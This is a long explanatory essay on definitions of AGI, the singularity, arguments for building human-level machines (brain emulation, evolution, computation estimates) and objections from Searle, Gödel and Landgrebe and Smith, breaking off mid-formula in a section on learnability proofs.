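# Whether a machine with human-level general intelligence can be built, and what it would mean for human uniqueness and the singularity

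## What human-level machine intelligence and the singularity mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks that people can, about as well as they can. Superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. The singularity is a predicted break in history that machine intelligence would cause. Mathematicians and computer scientists have argued about these ideas since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly as speculation. The argument became practical in the 2020s with large language models, programs that learn to write, calculate and program by learning to predict the next word of a text. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. Whether he was right depends on both what the model can do and how AGI is defined.

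### Turing's substitute question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he judged "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

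Players in Turing's imitation game type their answers so that only intellectual ability counts, not voice or appearance. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition that the witness gets wrong by a hundred after pausing for thirty seconds. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Language models have since passed some versions of the game.

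Failing Turing's test does not show that a machine cannot think. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that it fails the test. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the imitation game well.

### Three ways to define AGI

The term AGI came much later, and two people invented it separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces an early definition to a 1997 discussion of international security. Its author, the physicist Mark Gubrud, described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Hardly anyone noticed, and around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested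 the same term to colleagues who needed a book title. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the group learned of Gubrud's earlier use only when he turned up in an online discussion some years afterwards.

Legg's colleagues wanted a new name because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover chess programs and spam filters. In the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had expected machines that would both read Shakespeare and grease a car. But robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and the meaning of AGI narrowed to what a person can do at an internet-connected computer.

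Current definitions differ in what they count, and some count paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to something that matters to everyone and can in principle be measured. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the best system it had tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8% of an index of freelance projects to a professional standard. The best score was 2.5% when the index first appeared. But economic value is not a property of minds. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, and a narrow product can earn billions.

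A definition by breadth avoids this. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. The paper draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on novel problems, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total, since GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues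 warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, and they concede that equal weighting is one of many possible choices.

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects both approaches because both measure skill. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Without such controls, a developer can raise a system's skill by adding training data, and a high score then reflects the added data. *ARC-AGI Series*, in which ARC Prize presents the tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, accordingly defines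 AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. However, any actual test uses a particular family of puzzles and may end up measuring a talent for those puzzles.

### One system, several verdicts

These are different quantities, so the same machine can do well on one and badly on another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied each kind of definition to the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if outperforming people on a chosen set of tasks was enough. It failed the breadth standard, which also uses a well-educated adult for comparison but requires parity on every ability. It failed the learning standard too, and it could not be judged by the paid-work standard without evidence that the systems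 could replace workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another reader might grade the definitions differently, but the verdicts differ because the definitions count different things.

The split between the definitions is different for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for keeping its reasoning between turns, and 62.7% with a plainer harness, the software that connects a model to a task. With OpenAI's tools, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. By that measure of learning, it surpassed people. But *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu [吴], 2026) reports that it scored 41.4% and 59.3% on two tests closer to office and professional work. Success on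 a learning test is also not enough to meet the learning definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. ARC Prize points out that its environments have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and does not call Astra AGI.

Some of the confusion about AGI comes from treating generality and level of ability as the same thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could be tried on almost any task, though they were clumsy, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that he already considered them AGI. Others expect much more. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet first. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate the two dimensions with a scale that rates ability from "emerging" to "superhuman"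 and classifies systems separately as narrow or general. On that scale, superintelligence is a higher level in the same progression as AGI, and nothing makes the human level a natural stopping point.

Some psychologists also doubt that intelligence is a single scale. Alison Gopnik holds that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that being better at one ability can mean being worse at another, as with young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, the term "AGI" could still refer to a list of things a machine can do, but not to a single quantity that machines have more or less of.

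### Intelligence without consciousness

None of these definitions mentions consciousness, the subjective experience of, for example, seeing red or being in pain. Many people still assume AGI includes it. Agüera y Arcas remarks that when they ask about AGI, they often mean to ask whether the machine has a soul.

Professor Jefferson raised the same objection in a 1949 lecture, saying he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, whom we judge by how they talk and act. Turing thought consciousness was a real mystery, but that nobody had to solve it before asking how well a machine can perform. A machine could therefore meet every definition of AGI and leave open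 whether it feels anything. Conversely, a mouse may well feel pain despite lacking human-level intelligence.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops being well defined, as 1/x does at zero. Writers on technology have borrowed the word for at least three different ideas.

The oldest meaning of "singularity" is a mechanism that I. J. Good, a British statistician, called an "intelligence explosion". In Good (1962), people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend more to reach that of a baby, and spend a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The result would be "an explosive development in science". Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*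 (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The paper even claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still, is now called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the case where that process speeds up and carries machines far beyond human ability.

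In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument and added that people predict the future with models of how people behave, which no longer apply once minds greater than human drive events. He called that moment a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it first, as an "opaque wall across the future". He distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than ours from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

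Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the word "singularity" with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He uses it mainly to describe a rate of change, a future period when technology advances so quickly and has such deep effects that it permanently transforms human life. He puts the singularity at 2045, a date he reaches by extending exponential trends, chiefly in computing. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity because its value is finite at every date, so 2045 is the point at which Kurzweil judges the change to be profound enough to use the term.

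Kurzweil's version resembles a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which Vinge also quotes, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Vinge thought this missed the point. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The ideas are distinct, since technology could change very fast in ways that people foresee quite well, and machines could improve themselves for a while and then level off. Several technology executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had arrived or was near, and one critic complained in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of them had defined it.

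### What "human uniqueness" can mean

The idea that humans are special is just as vague. It can mean that humans have important qualities that nothing else has, a belief called human distinctiveness. Turing collected candidates for these qualities from people who were sure that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. A machine could outthink everyone alive and still lack some of these qualities. It could also have one of them, so that the quality was no longer unique to humans, without being better than people at anything.

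Superintelligence would, by definition, end humans' rank as the best thinkers. Turing wrote that "we like to believe that Man is in some subtle way superior", and he suspected that this feeling was strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. It is unclear how much losing that rank would matter, since machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago and few seem to mind.

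A third meaning is that human beings have a moral worth that other things lack, and that others owe them a certain treatment because of it. In the religious version, which Turing discussed and rejected, God gave souls only to men and women. Secular versions appeal to dignity. In both versions, worth does not depend on outperforming others. A newborn baby would score close to zero on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, but hardly anyone thinks it matters less than an adult. If a machine also turned out to have moral worth, humans would no longer be unique in this sense, but they would matter as much as before.

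### Possible, here, and running away

The claims that AGI is possible, that it has arrived, and that a singularity will follow are separate and need different evidence. Turing addressed the first when he asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in his imitation game, rather than whether the computers of 1950 would. Even if such computers are possible, that doesn't tell us when they will be built. Showing that AGI has arrived requires choosing a definition and measuring a real system against it, and a system that falls short today doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

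Building a machine with human-level intelligence would not automatically bring a singularity. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without human input, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI may come before or after AGI. Having the abilities of a well-educated adult is not enough for a machine to replace a research laboratory. Vinge himself described a future in which hardware became enormously powerful but no singularity followed, because nobody managed to automate the design work needed for further progress. He also allowed for a singularity without AGI, in which superhuman intelligence comes from biology or from people closely linked to their computers.

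## Arguments that such a machine can be built

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives two arguments that an intelligent machine is possible in principle, one based on the brain and the other on evolution. Both conclude that, "absent defeaters", people will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human "before long", which for Chalmers means within centuries. He includes the proviso about defeaters because a nuclear war or a worldwide ban could stop the work without showing that it was impossible. Chalmers numbers the premises, and anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of them.

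### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner would behave. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean only a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and biology gives little reason to treat the brain differently. The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain assumes that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy. The last premise, that such an emulation would be intelligent, is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

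J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds outdo any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he still regards it as mechanical, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes. This reply preserves the conclusion that such a machine can be built, but leaves open whether a digital computer would be enough.

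Some people deny that the brain is wholly mechanical, usually because they think a non-physical mind steers it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways a machine could not emulate. He does not regard the matter as settled.

### What the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle adds

A more formal version of the idea that computers can simulate physics builds on the classical Church-Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of a computer, can compute any function that an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch extended the thesis from calculation to physical systems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) gives his principle as the claim that a universal computing machine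 operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Ordinary computers fail this strict standard for quantum systems, so Deutsch introduced the universal quantum computer to meet it. If the brain is a finite physical system, a perfect simulation of it is therefore possible in principle.

This principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. It also assumes that the programmer has the right equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, say nobody can measure it.

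The computing power needed is a separate problem. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collects estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for emulating a brain at different levels of detail. The estimates range from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, so the molecular version would need about 10²⁵ Fugakus. Emulation is therefore practical only if most of the molecular detail makes no difference to behaviour.

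### Evolution and the search for a solution

Even if people cannot copy a brain, they might still build intelligence another way. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Chalmers argues that people, who can set goals and compare designs, should therefore be able to produce it too, and much faster.

A critic can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Our own existence does not answer the luck objection, because however poor the odds were, only creatures for whom evolution succeeded could ask the question. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case. Even if the argument works, it does not show how long the search would take. In 2010, Chalmers said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

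Most current AI comes from a search of this general kind. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that good weights exist for a very wide class of problems.

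Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs *K*, and any permitted error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer,

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

that differs from *f* by less than ε everywhere on *K*. Here *A*, *b* and *C* hold the adjustable weights, and σ is the fixed curve, which can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. Roughly speaking, each unit adds a bend, and with enough bends the network can follow any continuous shape.

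The universal approximation theorem implies that if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from everything a person has perceived to what the person does next, then some neural network approximates it. But that network might need an impractical number of units. The theorem also does not guarantee that training on finite data will find the right weights, and the evidence that training finds useful ones comes from practice. In addition, the theorem assumes a fixed function and a bounded set of inputs, while people keep meeting situations that nobody listed beforehand. Karl Weierstrass proved a similar guarantee for polynomials in 1885, and few people would take that as a reason to expect a polynomial to think.

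### How much computation a brain needs

Carlsmith's own estimate starts from how neurons communicate. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it affects other neurons. In a simple model, each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount, which takes a computer one arithmetic operation to calculate.

| Quantity | Low | High |
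|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The hundredfold allowance in the right-hand column leaves room for what the simple model omits, such as the way a synapse's effect changes over milliseconds, the neuron's decision to fire, and learning. Carlsmith uses lower firing rates than many earlier estimates did, largely because of the brain's limited energy. By one calculation, neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. He thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough for the task, and puts the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. But he warns that neuroscientists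 have no consensus on this.

In 2020 a V100, a chip common in AI work, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten of them, costing $100,000, reached Carlsmith's middle figure. Memory is now the tighter limit. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia chip, is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes. Storing one byte for each synapse in a human brain would fill roughly 350 to 3,500 of these chips, far fewer than large AI companies already own.

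Researchers have run networks of this size. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes an earlier simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. That simulation did not produce a digital person. Nobody has a complete map of a human brain's connections, and simulations on this scale serve mainly to test whether the hardware can run them.

A builder with enough computing power would still need a design for the machine. Carlsmith compares his project to studying an existing bridge to estimate how many bricks a bridge needs. The builder might learn from this that he has enough bricks, but not how to lay them. For learned systems, finding the design also takes far more computation than running it. Training one image-recognition network took about 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times as many as the roughly 10¹⁰ it used to classify a picture.

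Full access to a working machine does not guarantee that anyone will understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor whose every part they could observe and manipulate. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

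### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation of the writer's brain would instead recall the event or report that it could not.

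Emulation has advanced furthest in the fruit fly. To make a wiring diagram, or connectome, researchers slice the tissue, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. Software does most of the tracing, but *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly brain, took 33 person-years of human correction. The connectome records how many synapses join each pair of neurons, but not how strong the synapses are, how long signals take to cross them, or the electrical properties of the cells.

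In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues filled those gaps with simple assumptions. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to its synapse count times a single constant. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives the model's size as about 10⁵ neurons and 5 × 10⁷ synapses. The model correctly predicted how circuits behind feeding and grooming respond.

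Getting a brain model to control a body is harder. In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of its model walking in a virtual world. Eon had joined the brain model to the body using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) argued in *The digital sphinx* that a walking fly proves little. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body and trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Only the translating network had learned anything, and a random network could have replaced the worm's neurons. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that his company's fly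 was not a "full blown copy".

The next step was to leave out the training. Newer connectomes cover both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, the counterpart to a spinal cord, so a signal can run from the senses to the motor neurons within one map. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used 172,433 simulated neurons to control a simulated body, with no fitted parameters. Their fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, it reached 18%, and when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%.

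A rebuild of the experiment a month later gave a less impressive explanation for this result, which had looked like strong evidence that the wiring itself can navigate. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) found that a hand-written rule did the steering, and that the network fed it a single number, a measure of how attractive the odour was. The wiring had never worked out a path, and shuffling it makes the fly get lost because it spoils that number. In the paper's own tests on two connectomes, the wiring alone made the fly extend its proboscis towards sugar and resist a push on a leg joint. It did not hold the body upright, make the fly walk on six legs or keep it stable in the air.

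In a living fly, direct electrical contacts carry the escape signal to the muscle neuron that makes the animal jump. The connectome does not include these contacts, and in both studies the signal got through only after the researchers added them by hand. Failures like this are poor evidence that a brain cannot be simulated, because the models lack parts that biologists know matter. Hardware is not the obstacle to simulating a fly, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons on one chip.

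The shortage of data is much worse for people. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, in which researchers have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 identified cells. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, but at that price mapping 86 billion human neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to around $100 billion. A map would still not record the brain's activity, and no method has yet recorded individual activity in more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation perhaps a few decades away. A long delay would not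 refute the emulation argument, but anyone expecting AGI soon has to expect it from machine learning.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that even if the emulation worked, it might not have a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook and follows its rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

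Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle also argued that simulating a brain would not produce understanding. If the man opened and closed water valves in the pattern of a Chinese speaker's neurons, neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Chalmers disagrees. He holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of a mind.

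Whether a capable machine can be built does not depend on who is right about the Chinese room. Searle assumes that the room's answers are excellent, since otherwise the man's ignorance of Chinese would prove nothing. His argument therefore cannot show that a machine will fail at conversation or any other task used to define AGI. For this reason Chalmers sets the objection aside and considers only what a system does, adding that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

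### From human-level to superhuman machines

Showing that machines can exceed human intelligence takes a further argument. Chalmers asks whether the method that produced a human-level machine is "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, because beyond a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulated brains could still help by running faster or working in large groups. Machine learning looks much more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It would also be an odd coincidence if people could build machines as intelligent as themselves but no more so, though Chalmers does not rule that out.

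The step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman relies on Good's idea of machines that design better machines. It assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

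These percentages assume that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, which Gopnik, for one, denies. Chalmers shows that the argument does not need this assumption. It could use programming ability instead, provided that better programmers can build still better ones, and that the abilities people care about, such as doing science, improve along with programming ability. The thesis might also fail because a more intelligent system is not necessarily a better designer. However, it needs to hold for only one type of system, and only until that system reaches superintelligence.

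## Arguments that it cannot be built, and the replies

To show that AGI is impossible, and not just difficult, a critic has to name something that people can do and explain why no machine ever could. The explanation must not also rule out people. Most of the arguments have trouble meeting that condition, because human brains are also finite, learn from limited experience and make mistakes.

### Gödel's theorem

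In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. If such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, there are true statements it cannot prove. Gödel constructed a formula, G, that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

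The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which sets out to refute him, quotes his claim that there are unprovable formulae "which we can see to be true". The argument has three premises:

1. Whatever a machine can prove corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own formula G.
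3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.

The mathematician can then do something the machine cannot. The argument applies to any machine, so Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine. Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books to support his quantum view of the brain. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) points out that on this view human thought may still be a kind of computation, but one that a Turing machine cannot perform.

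The argument depends on its third premise. The mathematician can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a small textbook system, but the system in Lucas's argument is supposed to contain everything a mathematician would ever accept, and nobody could check that many rules for a hidden contradiction. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960. Mathematicians have missed contradictions in much shorter lists of rules. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a handful of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

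Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. But a programmer can also write a program that makes conjectures, checks them and withdraws the bad ones. Turing had made a similar point in a 1947 lecture, saying that theorems like Gödel's restrict only machines that are supposed never to make mistakes.

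Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. The second option would surprise few people, and it would not prevent AGI, because no well-educated adult can write down the formula G for his or her own mind, and a machine does not need to do so to match such an adult. Gödel's theorem also does not stop machines from doing important mathematics, and AI systems have proved famous conjectures.

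### Minds as systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they do not claim that the mind has a non-physical part. Their argument is about what mathematics can describe:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, in the technical sense of one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts.
2. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and approximately.
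3. Computers can only run mathematical models.

They conclude that no computer will ever reproduce the behaviour that such a system generates.

The formal support for this comes from ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, so $100 becomes about $265 after twenty rounds. But a typical player wins ten rounds, loses ten and ends up with about $35, so the average is a poor guide to any one player's result.

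Machine learning has a related weakness. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but the theory guarantees similar results on new examples only if the same unchanging process generates both. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings never stop changing, so good results in training don't ensure good results later, however much data a developer collects.

However, a machine might cope with new situations even if nothing guarantees that its training has prepared it for them. People also learn from a limited past with no such guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain copes with situations it was not prepared for, and they call this ability intelligence. They also think the brain is a physical system, so they need a further reason why an artificial system could not do the same. Their reason is that nobody will ever have an adequate mathematical model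 of the brain.

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which reproduces the real weather only in part. This limit matters only if matching human intelligence requires an accurate model of the mind. Under the usual definitions, an AGI has to do tasks well, but it doesn't have to say what a particular person would have said. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without modelling a grandmaster's brain, and evolution produced brains without modelling anything.

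Landgrebe and Smith regard a trained network as a model that captures only part of human language. But a network can be an incomplete model of a human speaker and still be good at a task, just as a chess program can play well without fully modelling a human player. They also argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole brain to work, since intoxication and mental illness disrupt such behaviour. But this does not show that a machine would need the same parts, just as a car stopping when its gearbox breaks does not show that every vehicle needs a gearbox.

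In an earlier version of their argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith reasoned that AGI is impossible because it would have to emulate human dialogue, and no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible. Language models now hold long conversations and pass some versions of Turing's game. The claim that dialogue cannot be modelled therefore looks false if a "model" is a program that converses well. It may be true if a model is a complete account of everything a speaker might say, but people can talk without having such an account.

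In their October 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument that computers can simulate any physical system, including a brain. They object that nobody can measure a brain's starting state, and that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow just one path through an unpredictable world, which it could not forecast. But the person whose brain was simulated could not forecast the world either, and a simulation with only that person's limitations would be as intelligent as that person. The missing measurements would prevent someone from copying a brain, but a machine can be trained without them.

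They respond to rising test scores by arguing that the tests are unreliable. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real open-source projects, was for a time a standard measure of AI ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses private code, leading models scored about 23% when it first appeared, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. But some of the flaws in the older test had lowered the models' scores by rejecting correct programs. SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder problems, which may explain part of the gap.

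Landgrebe and Smith warn against treating these failings as evidence that AGI is impossible, since a broken test cannot show that an ability is absent. But they predict that machines will fail tests that developers keep secret and continually renew, because in their view machines cannot cope with material unlike their training data. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against this prediction, although those games have fixed rules, which ordinary life often lacks.

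### A proof that learning from people is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-like behaviour must exist, but they offer a proof that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time by learning from examples.

The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer:

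- She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, free of errors and bias.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- She knows that a good enough program exists.
- She only has to succeed with some small probability, and her program only has to do slightly better than chance.

Let *n* be the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation *s*. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

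Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

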